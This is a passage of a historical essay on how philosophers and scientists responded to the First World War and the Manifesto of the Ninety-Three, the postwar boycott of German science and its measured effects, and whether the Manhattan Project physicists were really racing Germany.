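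Bergson sat on the committee that ran the series, but he disagreed with Durkheim about the role of German doctrine, which he called "an effect rather than a cause". He thought Germany had become predatory first and then looked for a philosophy to match, and that it would have imported one if it had not found one at home. This is more plausible than Durkheim's view as a general account of how governments use philosophers, but Bergson's own explanation, German national character, is just as untestable.

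J. H. Muirhead (1915), a philosopher at Birmingham, noted that most people in Britain believed philosophical ideas had played a decisive part in recent events. The historian Peter Hoeres compared British and German philosophers in *Krieg der Philosophen* (2004). According to Koch's summary in *The Battlefield of the Minds?* (2005), Hoeres found that neither side knew much about the other's current philosophy. The Germans attacked utilitarianism, the British attacked a philosophy of power, and their pictures of each other were mirror images. He also found that they differed very little about war itself, though the Germans were somewhat more military in outlook. This counts heavily against the idea that rival philosophies produced the war, because philosophers had absorbed these traditions more thoroughly than any general or minister and so should have disagreed about war more sharply than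 anyone.

Nearly all of them also described their own side as purely defensive. Troeltsch explained why in a speech of 1 July 1915. He said that democratic nations can fight only as whole peoples, and only for moral reasons that everyone can see, so they want to fight only defensive wars. He allowed that a nation might be defending either its political existence or its "spiritual and moral" substance. Almost any war could count as a defense of the latter, and Seeberg had submitted his petition for annexations eleven days before the speech. The two alliances could not both have been fighting defensively in the ordinary sense, as innocent victims of the other's attack. But both could have been afraid, as the security dilemma would suggest, and both could have been partly to blame. To find out, a philosopher had to examine diplomatic papers and troop movements, and knowing Kant and Hegel did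 not help with that.

### Dewey and Bourne on joining a war in order to steer it

American philosophers watched the war for more than two and a half years before their country entered it in April 1917. John Dewey, the most prominent of them, had published his own attempt to trace German conduct to German thought, in which he mainly blamed Kant. His argument for American entry was more practical. In essays of 1916, he defined violence as the wasteful use of force. He argued that it made no sense to object to force as such, because nobody achieves anything without it, and that people should instead ask whether force would reach a given end with less waste than the alternatives.

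In 1917 Dewey applied this to the war in the magazine *The New Republic*. He argued that the fighting would go on whatever pacifists felt about it, but that by joining, Americans could help to turn it towards an international organisation with real powers. He also thought the needs of war would accustom them to public control of industry at home. He complained that pacifists were keeping their consciences clean instead of attaching them to forces already moving.

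Randolph Bourne, a young critic who had studied at Columbia University and admired Dewey, replied in a small magazine, *The Seven Arts*. He argued that Dewey's method suits situations such as running a school, where people can try something, see how it works and change course. War, he thought, allows only one aim, victory, and a government at war suppresses whatever draws energy away from it. In his view, intellectuals who joined the war effort to influence it had already given way on the only question where their consent mattered, which was whether to support the war. In "The War and the Intellectuals" Bourne compared them to a child on the back of a mad elephant, who has no more chance of stopping it than a child on the ground. In "Twilight of Idols" he added that Dewey's followers had become so good at technique that they had stopped asking what it was for.

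Events soon supported Bourne's argument. Congress passed the Espionage Act in June 1917, and prosecutors used it against opponents of the war. In October, Columbia, where Dewey taught, dismissed two professors for opposing government war policy. *The Seven Arts* closed that autumn after its patron withdrew her money because she was unhappy with its line on the war. Dewey admitted that he had underestimated the intolerance. After the peace treaty of 1919, he also conceded that the pacifists had much to say in their own favour. But he still blamed the failure on idealists who had not used American power to settle terms with the Allies while those terms were still open.

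That defence supports much of Bourne's point, since the time to set conditions was before joining the war. But staying out might not have achieved more. Wilson got a League of Nations from the peace conference, although the United States never joined it. A neutral United States would have had no seat at the conference from which to ask for one. Bourne saw more clearly than Dewey what war would do to its supporters, but he had less to say about the threat from German submarines.

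### Bertrand Russell

Hoeres found that Bertrand Russell, the Cambridge logician, accounted for almost all the pacifism among British philosophers. Koch calls him a "patriot-pacifist", which fits Russell's later recollection that he had wanted Germany's defeat as ardently as any retired colonel.

In "The Ethics of War" (1915), Bertrand Russell judged wars by their effects on human welfare. He defended some wars fought for a principle, and even some colonial conquests, because he thought the conquests had spread a higher civilisation, an argument that few readers would accept today. He classed the war of 1914 as a war of prestige between powers at much the same level of civilisation, and thought that no victory could be worth the deaths or the lasting hatred and coarsening. He also argued, against his friend Gilbert Murray, that British ministers had secretly tied themselves to France and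 would have fought for it even if Germany had left Belgium alone. He may have been right about the ministers, but that does not settle whether defending Belgium was a good reason to fight. Russell also suggested that an invaded people might refuse to cooperate with its occupiers, which was easier to suggest in Cambridge than in Louvain, where people were living under German occupation.

In 1916 Bertrand Russell wrote a leaflet about Ernest Everett, a conscientious objector whom a court martial had sentenced to two years' hard labour. When the authorities prosecuted people for distributing it, Russell told *The Times* that he was the author. A court fined him £100 in June, and in July the council of Trinity College dismissed him from his lectureship. The government refused him a passport to teach at Harvard. In 1918 a magistrate sent him to prison for six months for suggesting in an article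 that the American army might intimidate strikers in England. He had books and paper in his cell and wrote an introduction to mathematical philosophy. Everett and other objectors who lacked Russell's name and connections had a much harder time.

Russell helped an organisation that supported men who refused conscription, and he continued a public argument that most of his colleagues had dropped, though he did not shorten the war. Trinity offered him his post back after the war. He was also willing to change his mind when circumstances changed. He supported the war against Hitler and later campaigned against nuclear weapons.

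### Benda's charge of treason

In 1927 the French essayist Julien Benda published *La trahison des clercs* (usually translated as *The Treason of the Intellectuals*). By *clercs* he meant people whose work does not aim at practical results, such as scholars, artists, priests and philosophers. He argued that for centuries they had kept people from calling evil good, though not from doing it, by upholding standards of truth and justice that applied to everyone. Since the late nineteenth century they had instead supplied theories for national, class and racial passions. Benda thought German scholars had started this and French nationalists such as Maurice Barrès and Charles Maurras had followed. Sinclair counts Benda among those who repeated in France the German accusation that Bergson was a chauvinist.

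Benda had himself backed France during the war, and he saw no inconsistency in this because he never asked intellectuals to stay out of politics. He had defended Alfred Dreyfus, the Jewish officer whom the French army had wrongly convicted of spying, and he thought a scholar could rightly judge that Germany was the aggressor in 1914. In his view, intellectuals committed treason when they supported a country because it was their own.

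This principle is sound but hard for outsiders to apply, because the nationalists rarely admitted to being nationalists. Bergson said he was defending universal civilisation, and Troeltsch said Germany was fighting for the freedom of all peoples. Readers can at least compare what a scholar says about a rival state with what he says when his own state does the same thing. Bergson condemned German expansion as the work of a soulless machine, but described French rule in Morocco as the release of a people's frustrated energies.

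Paul Nizan, a younger critic of Benda, made the opposite complaint. In *Les chiens de garde* (1932) he argued that philosophers who claim to stand above politics are siding with whoever already holds power. Nizan was a Communist and had the power of the French middle class in mind, but his objection also applies to war. Even the German chancellor had admitted that invading Belgium was wrong, so a scholar who declined in August 1914 to judge between Belgium and the invading army would have been treating an admitted wrong as a matter of opinion.

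## Which scientists refused or recanted after 1914, and what did the break cost science?

The best-known German protest against the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three had four signatures and did not appear in print until 1917. Georg Friedrich Nicolai, a heart specialist who had treated the German empress and taught physiology at Berlin University, drafted it in mid-October 1914 with the physicist Albert Einstein and the astronomer Wilhelm Foerster. In the *Manifesto to the Europeans* (1914), as translated in the Einstein Papers, they argued that technology had brought the states of Europe as close together as the cities of ancient Greece once were, so Europe could ruin itself by fratricidal war as Greece had. They expected the war to have no victor. They thought scientists and artists should have cared most about maintaining ties across borders, but had so far spoken "least of all of peace". If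 this attitude spread among educated people, the drafters thought, it would endanger the survival of the nations the war was supposed to protect.

They wanted educated people in every country to use their influence to keep the peace terms from causing further wars. They also wanted a united Europe but left open how to achieve it. As a first step, they asked those whom Goethe had called "good Europeans" to send in their signatures.

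The drafters did not answer the six denials in the earlier Manifesto of the Ninety-Three, and they said nothing about Belgium or who had started the war. Readers in Louvain would have found the silence about Belgium hard to forgive, but these omissions made it easier for Foerster to support the appeal, because he had signed the Manifesto himself and soon regretted it.

Nicolai sent the text privately to a large number of professors. According to editorial commentary in the Einstein Papers, only Otto Buek, a philosophy graduate of Marburg, agreed to sign alongside the three drafters. Nicolai (1918) recalled in *The Biology of War* that many others replied with sympathy but would not sign. One doubted that the comparison with Greece was historically accurate, another thought it was too late for a manifesto, a third thought it was too early, and a fourth did not think scientists should involve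 themselves in the turmoil of the world. Nicolai dropped the plan because a short appeal was worth little without famous names.

None of Nicolai's correspondents mentioned fear in these replies, though it may have mattered more than their stated objections. They had read his text closely enough to dispute its analogy with Greek history, whereas many of the Ninety-Three had signed their own manifesto without seeing it.

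Nicolai suffered heavily for opposing the war. He announced lectures on war and human evolution for the summer of 1915, but the army called him up as a doctor and later confined him in the fortress of Graudenz, where he turned his notes into a book. Someone got the manuscript to a publisher in Zurich, and the authorities banned the book from Germany. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science records that he was court-martialled and demoted for his activities. In 1918 he escaped to Denmark in a German aeroplane. After the war, nationalist students rioted until he could no longer lecture in Berlin. A group of academics defended him in January 1920, in a statement published in the Einstein Papers as *In Support of Georg Nicolai* (1920), but two years later he left for Argentina. Einstein, who was already famous and held Swiss citizenship, kept his post throughout.

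### Second thoughts among the signers

According to Constance Reid's 1970 biography, David Hilbert refused to sign the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three because he could not tell whether the sentences beginning "It is not true" were true. Nicolai developed the same objection at length. He thought that most of the manifesto's six denials concerned matters of judgement, such as whether Germany had acted under compulsion, which nobody could settle with a flat "not true". He argued that the signers could have had only hearsay about what soldiers had done in Belgium. Nicolai wrote that anyone may believe what he likes unless he is speaking as a representative of science.

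Some signers changed their minds within weeks, and several wrote to Nicolai in December 1914 to say so. In June 1915 the magazine *Die Aktion* reprinted the Manifesto without comment, and one signer complained that it was an insult to keep attributing such views to him. Nicolai was pleased by the change of heart but amused that the man took offence at the reminder.

The physicist Max Planck publicly qualified his signature during the war. In an open letter to his colleague Hendrik Lorentz, which a Dutch newspaper printed in the spring of 1916, he explained that the wording reflected the patriotic excitement of the first weeks and had given a false impression of what the signers felt. He wrote that he could not answer for every act of every German, that parts of intellectual and moral life lay beyond the struggles of nations, and that a person could love his country and still respect citizens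 of an enemy state. He no longer vouched for the facts, but he stood by the declaration of solidarity with the German army.

After the war the pacifist lawyer Hans Wehberg asked the Manifesto's surviving signers whether they still supported it. The *Berliner Tageblatt* published his results in October 1919. Of 78 survivors, 39 disowned the Manifesto, 16 stood by it and 23 did not reply. A cable printed a year later in the New Zealand newspaper *Dominion* as *"Kultur" Manifesto* listed 18 signers as dead, 16 as refusing to recant and 17 as silent, which leaves 42 who recanted. The often repeated figure of "some sixty" who regretted signing, which Tel Aviv University takes from a 1921 New York Times article, seems to include those who did not reply.

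Those who recanted gave different reasons. An American newspaper report, *Tragic Mistake*, quotes several of them. The writer Herbert Eulenberg said the signers had believed Germany was defending itself against an underhand attack. Lujo Brentano, who had signed without reading the text, said he bitterly regretted signing once he saw it. The conductor Felix Weingartner wrote much the same. Eulenberg was admitting that he had been wrong about the war, while Brentano was admitting that he had signed carelessly, which a man could do without changing his opinion of the war.

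One of the 16 who stood firm wrote that he had reread the text sentence by sentence and could still sign every line. Eduard Meyer, another of the 16, had private doubts in October 1914, so it is very unlikely that he kept his name on it because he found the evidence convincing. Wehberg believed that false pride stopped many signers from admitting their regret.

The nationalist writer Max Hildebert Boehm offered a more respectable reason for refusing to recant. The French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, had just told the Senate that the Manifesto was a worse crime than any other German act he knew of. In *Clemenceau und die 93 deutschen Intellektuellen*, Boehm granted that some of the Manifesto's statements now looked doubtful, but argued that this didn't matter because signing had been a political act by which scholars identified with their people at war. He thought it would be shameful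 to retract it while the victor was accusing them of lying. His model was the poet Richard Dehmel, who had served at the front and who did not endorse every claim but would not disown having taken a stand.

Boehm describes the motives of many signers well, but his defence undermines the case they made in 1914. They had asked neutral readers to believe them about Louvain because they were scholars. If their signatures expressed loyalty regardless of the facts, neutral readers were right to ignore them.

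Wehberg's figures also require some caution. He was a known pacifist, he wrote to people whose country had lost the war, and Boehm complained that the newspaper had chosen its extracts one-sidedly. Some of the 39 may have hoped, as Wehberg did, to improve Germany's standing abroad.

### The boycott of German and Austrian science

Allied scientists began to talk of punishment almost at once. In October 1914 the British chemist William Ramsay, a Nobel laureate, called in *Nature* for "restrictions of the Teutons" after the war. Shortly before the fighting ended, Allied scientists met and declared that they could not resume personal relations with their enemies until the Central Powers (Germany and its allies) "can be readmitted into the concert of civilized nations". *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) reports that at a second conference, more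 than 200 scientists from 12 Allied countries founded the International Research Council, which replaced the International Association of Academies. Its statutes excluded the former Central Powers.

The Council kept scientists from those countries out of international associations and meetings, including many that had no formal link with it. The ban on Germans covered every international conference in 1919, about 85 per cent in 1920, about 60 per cent in the next two years and about half in 1924 and 1925. The organisers of the first post-war mathematics congress moved it from Stockholm to Strasbourg, which France had just recovered from Germany. Germany had sent 70 delegates to the previous congress, at Cambridge in 1912, but sent none to Strasbourg in 1920 or Toronto in 1924 because the organisers did not invite any.

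Scientists were excluded for being German, whatever their stance on the war. Hilbert had refused to sign the Manifesto, but the mathematicians shut him out along with those who had signed. Einstein was almost the only exception. The organisers of the Solvay conferences, small meetings of leading physicists in Brussels, invited him and no other German in 1921 and 1924, partly because of his reputation as an internationalist. He declined the second invitation because they had not invited his German colleagues.

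Recanting did not help either, at least not quickly. In 1922, more than two years after Wehberg's results became public, the Allied majority on the Council rejected neutral scientists' proposal to let the Central countries join. The Allies softened over the next few years, and in June 1926 the Council invited Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria to become members. The German academies declined, but the boycott was effectively over. Two years later, Hilbert gave the opening address at the congress in Bologna and said that "for mathematics, the whole cultural world is a single country." Germany sent 106 mathematicians to the congress, more than any country except Italy.

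### Measuring the damage

Iaria and two fellow economists tried to measure how much the break had harmed science. They used a 1914 directory to list the world's university scientists and collected the papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. They added Nobel Prize nominations and the text of 2.5 million American patents.

The economists also measured how long journals took to reach Harvard by comparing publication dates with the stamps librarians put on each issue when it arrived. Before the war a German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days. In 1917 it took about 500, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Delivery of the British journal *Nature* slowed from 10 days to 27 during the war. Harvard had one of the richest university libraries in the world, so scientists elsewhere probably waited longer.

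To see whether scientists were losing touch with enemy research, the economists took 35,126 papers and sorted their references to work from the previous five years by whether it came from the author's own country, a foreign country in the same camp, or the enemy camp. After 1914 the enemy camp's share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, which the economists call a decline of about 85 per cent. The 85 per cent figure overstates the drop in the enemy share, because scientists were also citing their own countrymen more. The yearly estimates imply that about 26 per cent of recent references went to enemy research before the war, and about 7 per cent at the lowest point, around 1919. The share going to foreigners in the same camp hardly changed. Citations between the camps then recovered, but not fully by 1930. The fall was somewhat larger in Allied papers than in those from the Central Powers,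 so the boycott also affected the scientists who organised it.

The economists conclude that most authors failed to cite newer enemy papers because they did not know them, not out of spite. Spiteful authors would presumably have stopped citing enemy research from before the war as well, but those citations did not fall after 1914. The result held even without the chemists, whose work on gas had caused the most resentment. The titles of papers in the two camps also grew less alike, as measured by a statistical method that recognises related words.

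Whether this harmed research is a separate question, since two groups working apart might have explored more ideas between them. To answer it, the economists compared fields that had depended on the enemy with fields that had not. Of the references that American biochemists made to top research before 1914, 32 per cent went to the future enemy camp, mostly to Germany. Among American biologists the figure was 6 per cent. If losing contact did damage, the biochemists should have suffered more. The economists made this comparison across all fields and countries for 8,734 scientists who already held university posts by 1914. In simplified form, they estimated:

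papers per year = β × (pre-war reliance on top enemy research, counted only after 1914) + the scientist's own average + the average for that year + other controls

Output fell more for scientists who had depended more on enemy research, and β, which measures this effect per unit of dependence, was clearly negative. American biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year after 1914 than they would have if their output had moved in line with the biologists'. Italian physicists, who had depended on enemy research more than almost anyone, published about 55 per cent fewer than the estimate implies for a field that had cited only its own country's best work.

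Losing the very best work mattered most. The economists defined top research by its citations up to the present, so nobody at the time could have known exactly which papers would qualify. When they counted the top 1 per cent of papers, β was −1.73, compared with −0.78 for the top 3 per cent and −0.38 for the top 5 per cent. A given share of references to the top 1 per cent therefore led to roughly twice the decline of the same share to the top 3 per cent. But scientists cited the top 3 per cent roughly twice as often, so the total loss at average levels of reliance is about the same on either count. This fits the economists' view that the knowledge frontier is narrow, because the total should have been larger for the top 3 per cent if losing the papers just below the top 1 per cent had also done much harm.

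The quality of research fell along with the quantity. For scientists as dependent on the enemy as the American biochemists, the chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell by about 0.001 a year, compared with a prewar chance of about 0.001. These scientists also introduced fewer new words in the titles of their papers, which the economists took as a sign of new concepts. One such word was "magnetron", from an American paper of 1923, which later appeared more than 9,500 times in patents for devices such as radar and microwave ovens. The affected scientists' new words also appeared less often in American patents granted 15 to 30 years later. Scientists who had published more than the median before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest in absolute terms, but the less productive scientists lost more relative to their prewar output.

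These comparisons are between groups, so they do not measure the total loss to science. If the war had cut every field's output by a third, the estimate of β would have been zero. The comparisons also do not establish that losing the enemy's research was worse than losing that of allies. The estimated loss from dependence on allies was about half that from dependence on the enemy and might be due to chance, but the difference between the two estimates might also be due to chance (p = 0.136 for the top 1 per cent).

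It is also hard to be sure that missing knowledge caused the decline. The economists allowed for deaths and for fighting on a country's territory, and their strictest version compared scientists only with others in the same field and camp. They also tried leaving out chemists and, in a separate test, counting only papers in journals from the scientist's own side. The result held each time. But a country whose biochemists read German papers may also have bought German instruments and sent its students to German laboratories, and the war cut those off as well. By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war, yet the fields that had depended on enemy research had not recovered their relative position by 1930. Late journals alone cannot easily explain that. Lost personal contacts and a generation of students trained at home might, though the study does not measure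 them.

The effects of the boycott are hard to separate from those of the war. In the citation figures, the relative fall was 0.22 during the war, 0.25 during the boycott and 0.19 afterwards, so the scientists' own ban may well have prolonged the damage. But the main estimates of lost output treat everything after 1914 as a single period, and the boycott followed the war too closely for its effect to be isolated. The economists' own summary, *Should Chinese citizens be kept away from sensitive research at US universities?* (LSE Business Review, 2018), which applied the findings to American plans to restrict Chinese researchers, goes further than the evidence by attributing the fall in papers to barriers "during the boycott". Much of the decline began during the war, when a German journal would have reached Harvard late whatever its readers thought of the Manifesto.

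## Were the physicists who built the atomic bomb in a race with Germany?

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that a uranium nucleus can split in two when hit by a neutron, one of the particles that make up the nucleus. News of this process, nuclear fission, spread around the world within weeks through the contacts that scientists had rebuilt in the late 1920s, and by January physicists all over the United States were discussing it. Each split gives off energy. If it also gives off more than one neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, and a fast enough chain reaction would make a bomb.

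Nuclear fission was discovered in Germany, and some of the people best able to exploit it were German. Werner Heisenberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on quantum mechanics, stayed in Germany, as did his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), many physicists in America thought Germany might be two years ahead and assumed that its best scientists had the support of all of German industry.

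Many of the physicists who raised the alarm were refugees. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller were Hungarian, and Victor Weisskopf was Austrian. Enrico Fermi had left Italy because its race laws threatened his Jewish wife. Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of 1945, that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly realised what needed doing. Szilard kept two suitcases packed in Berlin during the first weeks of Hitler's rule, and took a nearly empty train to Vienna around 1 April 1933. The next day the same train was full, and the Nazis stopped it at the border and questioned everyone on board. The experience taught him not to wait for certainty about the Nazis, but it was not evidence of what German physicists were doing with uranium.

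### Szilard's attempt to keep the chain reaction secret

Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Some also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

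After the news of fission, Szilard tried again, starting with Fermi at Columbia University in New York. Fermi first responded "Nuts!" Isidor Rabi, a colleague, went with Szilard to ask Fermi why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

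On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team of nuclear physicists in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He added that he was writing only in case he later had to send a cable, and for weeks none came. Fermi wrote to Joliot on 4 February. He said he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and did not bring up secrecy. According to later interviews reported in Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the French concluded that the idea of secrecy had lapsed. They announced in *Nature* on 18 March that fission releases neutrons.

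By then Szilard's and Fermi's groups had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the editor to hold them back. Fermi disliked this but gave way to the majority. On 31 March Weisskopf cabled a plan to Hans Halban, a friend on Joliot's team. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised their support.

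The French answer is in the correspondence between Joliot and Szilard. On 5 April, Joliot cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported on related work in Washington. Szilard replied that the Washington results were harmless and that the group there had promised to cooperate. Joliot's team considered this and decided to publish. In a letter later that month, Joliot agreed with the principle of a pact but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

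Joliot had other reasons, which Weart collected. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team needed to be first if it was to raise money for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. The plan also appeared to come from two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. The French were also right that the only kind of bomb anyone had yet imagined, a mass of many tons of natural uranium, would not have worked.

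Columbia then published too, partly through a misunderstanding. Rabi discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that the secret was out, but Szilard had told the man and sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April the French published a measurement showing that each fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that a secret meeting about fission was held in Germany a week later, and that a secret project at the war office soon followed. Withholding the measurement might have delayed this work, but probably not for long. Once they knew of fission, Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another, and German physicists could do the same.

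In 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more readily. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the graphite available to him and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German army chose heavy water instead, a rare form of water that came almost entirely from one plant in occupied Norway. Bothe's measurement was sound, but German graphite contained more impurities than American graphite. Fermi's figure would have shown Bothe how much better a purer sample could be, so withholding it may well have affected the German choice.

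### The Einstein letter

In July 1939 Szilard and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy up uranium from the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the queen of the Belgians, so they drove out to Long Island to ask him to write to her. The plan soon changed, and on 2 August Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted.

The letter is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Szilard called powerful bombs conceivable, "though much less certain" than the chain reaction, and wrote that one bomb, carried into a port by boat, might destroy the port and some of its surroundings. He asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists and help them find money. He ended by warning that German research had already begun.

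Roosevelt set up a committee, whose first grant was $6,000. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, cites an estimate that the government had spent only about $300,000 by November 1941. The decisive push came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, worked out that a fairly small lump of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode. Uranium-235 is the isotope, or form, that makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The British sent their findings to Washington, where the committee's chairman filed them without showing them to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to the United States in 1941 to find out why nobody had replied, and told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the findings directly.

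Roosevelt approved a serious effort that autumn, and in 1942 the army took it over as the Manhattan Project. By Ord's figures, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after September 1942 as in the three years before. So Einstein's letter got the government's attention, but a British calculation persuaded it to fund the work on a large scale. If the government had really believed it was two years behind Hitler, it would hardly have moved so slowly in the first two years of the war.

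### What the Germans did

The German army took charge of a group of physicists known as the Uranium Club when war broke out. In December 1941, as the campaign in Russia went wrong, an order went out to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army reviewed the uranium work in February 1942 and handed it back to a civilian research council. In June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that an atomic bomb was not worth attempting, and the V-2 rocket programme went ahead instead. German scientists thought separating uranium-235 was too big a task for wartime, and Hitler expected any bomb to come too late. Germany was also short of factories and workers. The V-2 cost about two billion marks and the entire uranium project about ten million.

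German work on reactors continued. By one measure it was roughly level with American work in the middle of 1942, when Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Fermi's group in America both built experimental piles that produced more neutrons than they absorbed. But Fermi already had tons of material, while Heisenberg had hundreds of kilograms. By December Fermi had a self-sustaining reactor in Chicago. The Germans were still trying to build one when the war ended.

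Historians disagree about how hard German scientists tried to build a bomb. Mark Walker, the leading authority, holds that the Germans knew a good deal in theory but never made the bomb more than a side project, according to Wellerstein's summary of his work in *When bad history meets bad journalism* (2015). Walker has also written that the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp, de Klerk and Reed reject this in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (2026). They argue that nobody in Germany made a calculation like Frisch and Peierls's, which had taken a few days, and that without one no official could sensibly have ordered a bomb project. Heisenberg's description of a uranium explosive filled half a page of a 42-page report on reactors.

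Wellerstein, however, mentions that in 1942 scientists in the German army's ordnance office estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of pure uranium-235, which is about right. Some Germans evidently had a fair idea of the size of a bomb. Still, Popp and colleagues find no work on the physics of an explosion in the technical part of the army's 1942 review, apart from Heisenberg's early sketch of an exploding reactor.

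The best evidence of what Heisenberg understood comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists from July 1945 and secretly recorded them. When one of them wondered aloud about microphones, Heisenberg laughed and called the British "a bit old-fashioned in that respect". The news of Hiroshima astounded the men, because they had believed they were far ahead. Heisenberg told the others that a bomb would need a ball of uranium 54 centimetres in radius, weighing about a ton. The true figure for a bare sphere of uranium-235 is 52 kilograms. Walker attributes the mistake to temporary confusion, while Popp and colleagues think that Heisenberg had never tried to calculate the figure because his job was to design a reactor.

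While still in the house, the scientists also began to say that they had held back on purpose to keep Hitler from winning. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) calls this story self-serving. Some of the scientists, including Hahn, were plainly relieved that Germany had not built the weapon, but their relief does not show that they had prevented it. A physicist who had got the quantity wrong by a factor of nearly twenty had little basis for claiming that he had kept the secret from Hitler.

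### Could Germany have built one?

Popp and colleagues use the costs and timetables of the Manhattan Project to try to determine what was possible for Germany. They rule out a uranium bomb. The two isotopes of uranium are chemically identical and differ in mass by little more than one per cent, so separating them takes a great many small steps. The American separation plants took most of the project's money and labour, and similar plants in Germany would have been easy targets for bombers.

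Plutonium was the cheaper route to a bomb. It forms in a reactor when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons, and chemists can extract it without separating isotopes. The American plutonium works at Hanford cost about half as much as the V-2 programme. A reactor makes roughly three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, so a 100-megawatt reactor would need about 80 days to make the six kilograms in one bomb.

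Germany was far from having such a reactor. The first American heavy-water reactor used some 6,300 kilograms of heavy water and ran at only 0.3 megawatts. At that power, it would have taken about seventy years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Heisenberg's last experiment, in 1945, used 1,400 kilograms of heavy water. Improved methods eventually raised heavy-water production to 180 kilograms a month, but at that rate it would have taken almost three years to produce enough for even the small American reactor.

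Time also limited the German project. In June 1940 two American physicists published a paper from which a good physicist could infer that a reactor would make plutonium and that plutonium would explode. German scientists read the paper, which was the last American one on fission to appear during the war. To affect the war's outcome, German bombs had to be ready by about June 1944, when the Allies landed in Normandy. Germany therefore had about four years to design reactors, build them underground, handle intensely radioactive fuel and work out how to detonate plutonium, the hardest problem the Americans faced.

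German physicists also lacked a working cyclotron, the particle accelerator they needed to make the first traces of plutonium for study. Two occupied cities had one, but Heisenberg and Weizsäcker helped block the removal of the cyclotron in Copenhagen, and the German physicist in charge in Paris kept the Uranium Club away from the other.

Popp and colleagues conclude that a few plutonium bombs were just possible, with a low chance of success, if Germany had begun an all-out project by about mid-1940. Even for that, they had to assume that everything went well. But in mid-1940 Germany had just beaten France in six weeks, and nobody in charge thought it needed a new weapon. The American paper had no effect on the army's programme, which went on studying reactors.

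### What the Allies knew, and when

Some of the evidence about Germany's progress was in published research. German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by the people a bomb project would have needed most. In Britain, Peierls went through the journals for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. "On the whole, my findings were reassuring", he later wrote. He and Klaus Fuchs, a fellow refugee, were still fairly calm in a report of August 1942. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from the fact that Heisenberg had time to edit a book on cosmic rays.

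None of this was proof, because a government running a secret project could well have told its physicists to go on publishing. Fuchs had warned in an earlier report that one of the German papers might be a "blind". The Americans had given themselves away by not publishing. In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that famous names had vanished from American journals and guessed that the work had become secret.

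Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) goes further, claiming that Britain knew by the summer of 1942 that German work was only exploratory, and that sharing this might have prevented the atomic age. Its evidence is a report from a Norwegian source that heavy water from the occupied plant was going to just two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. Small deliveries to two places suggest experiments, but every bomb project begins with experiments, including the American one. The British could not learn from a list of addresses what Speer would decide that June or whether he would change his mind. Roosevelt had also approved a serious effort the previous autumn. The report justified further investigation, and it is a pity if nobody in Washington saw it, but it did not establish that German work was only exploratory.

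The Americans were slow to investigate the German programme. In 1942 scientists on the bomb project tried to gather news through their own contacts in Europe, with little success. Because of compartmentalisation, regular military intelligence officers could not be told about atomic energy, so they would not have recognised a clue. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not take control of atomic intelligence until the summer of 1943. Ord finds it surprising that Britain and America did so little spying on the German programme when fear of it was their main reason for building a bomb.

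In March 1944 Oppenheimer, then director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, studied a German paper on the half-life of uranium. He thought it might be a deception. If it was genuine, it suggested that the Germans were very far behind, since they were openly publishing work on a subject the Americans kept secret.

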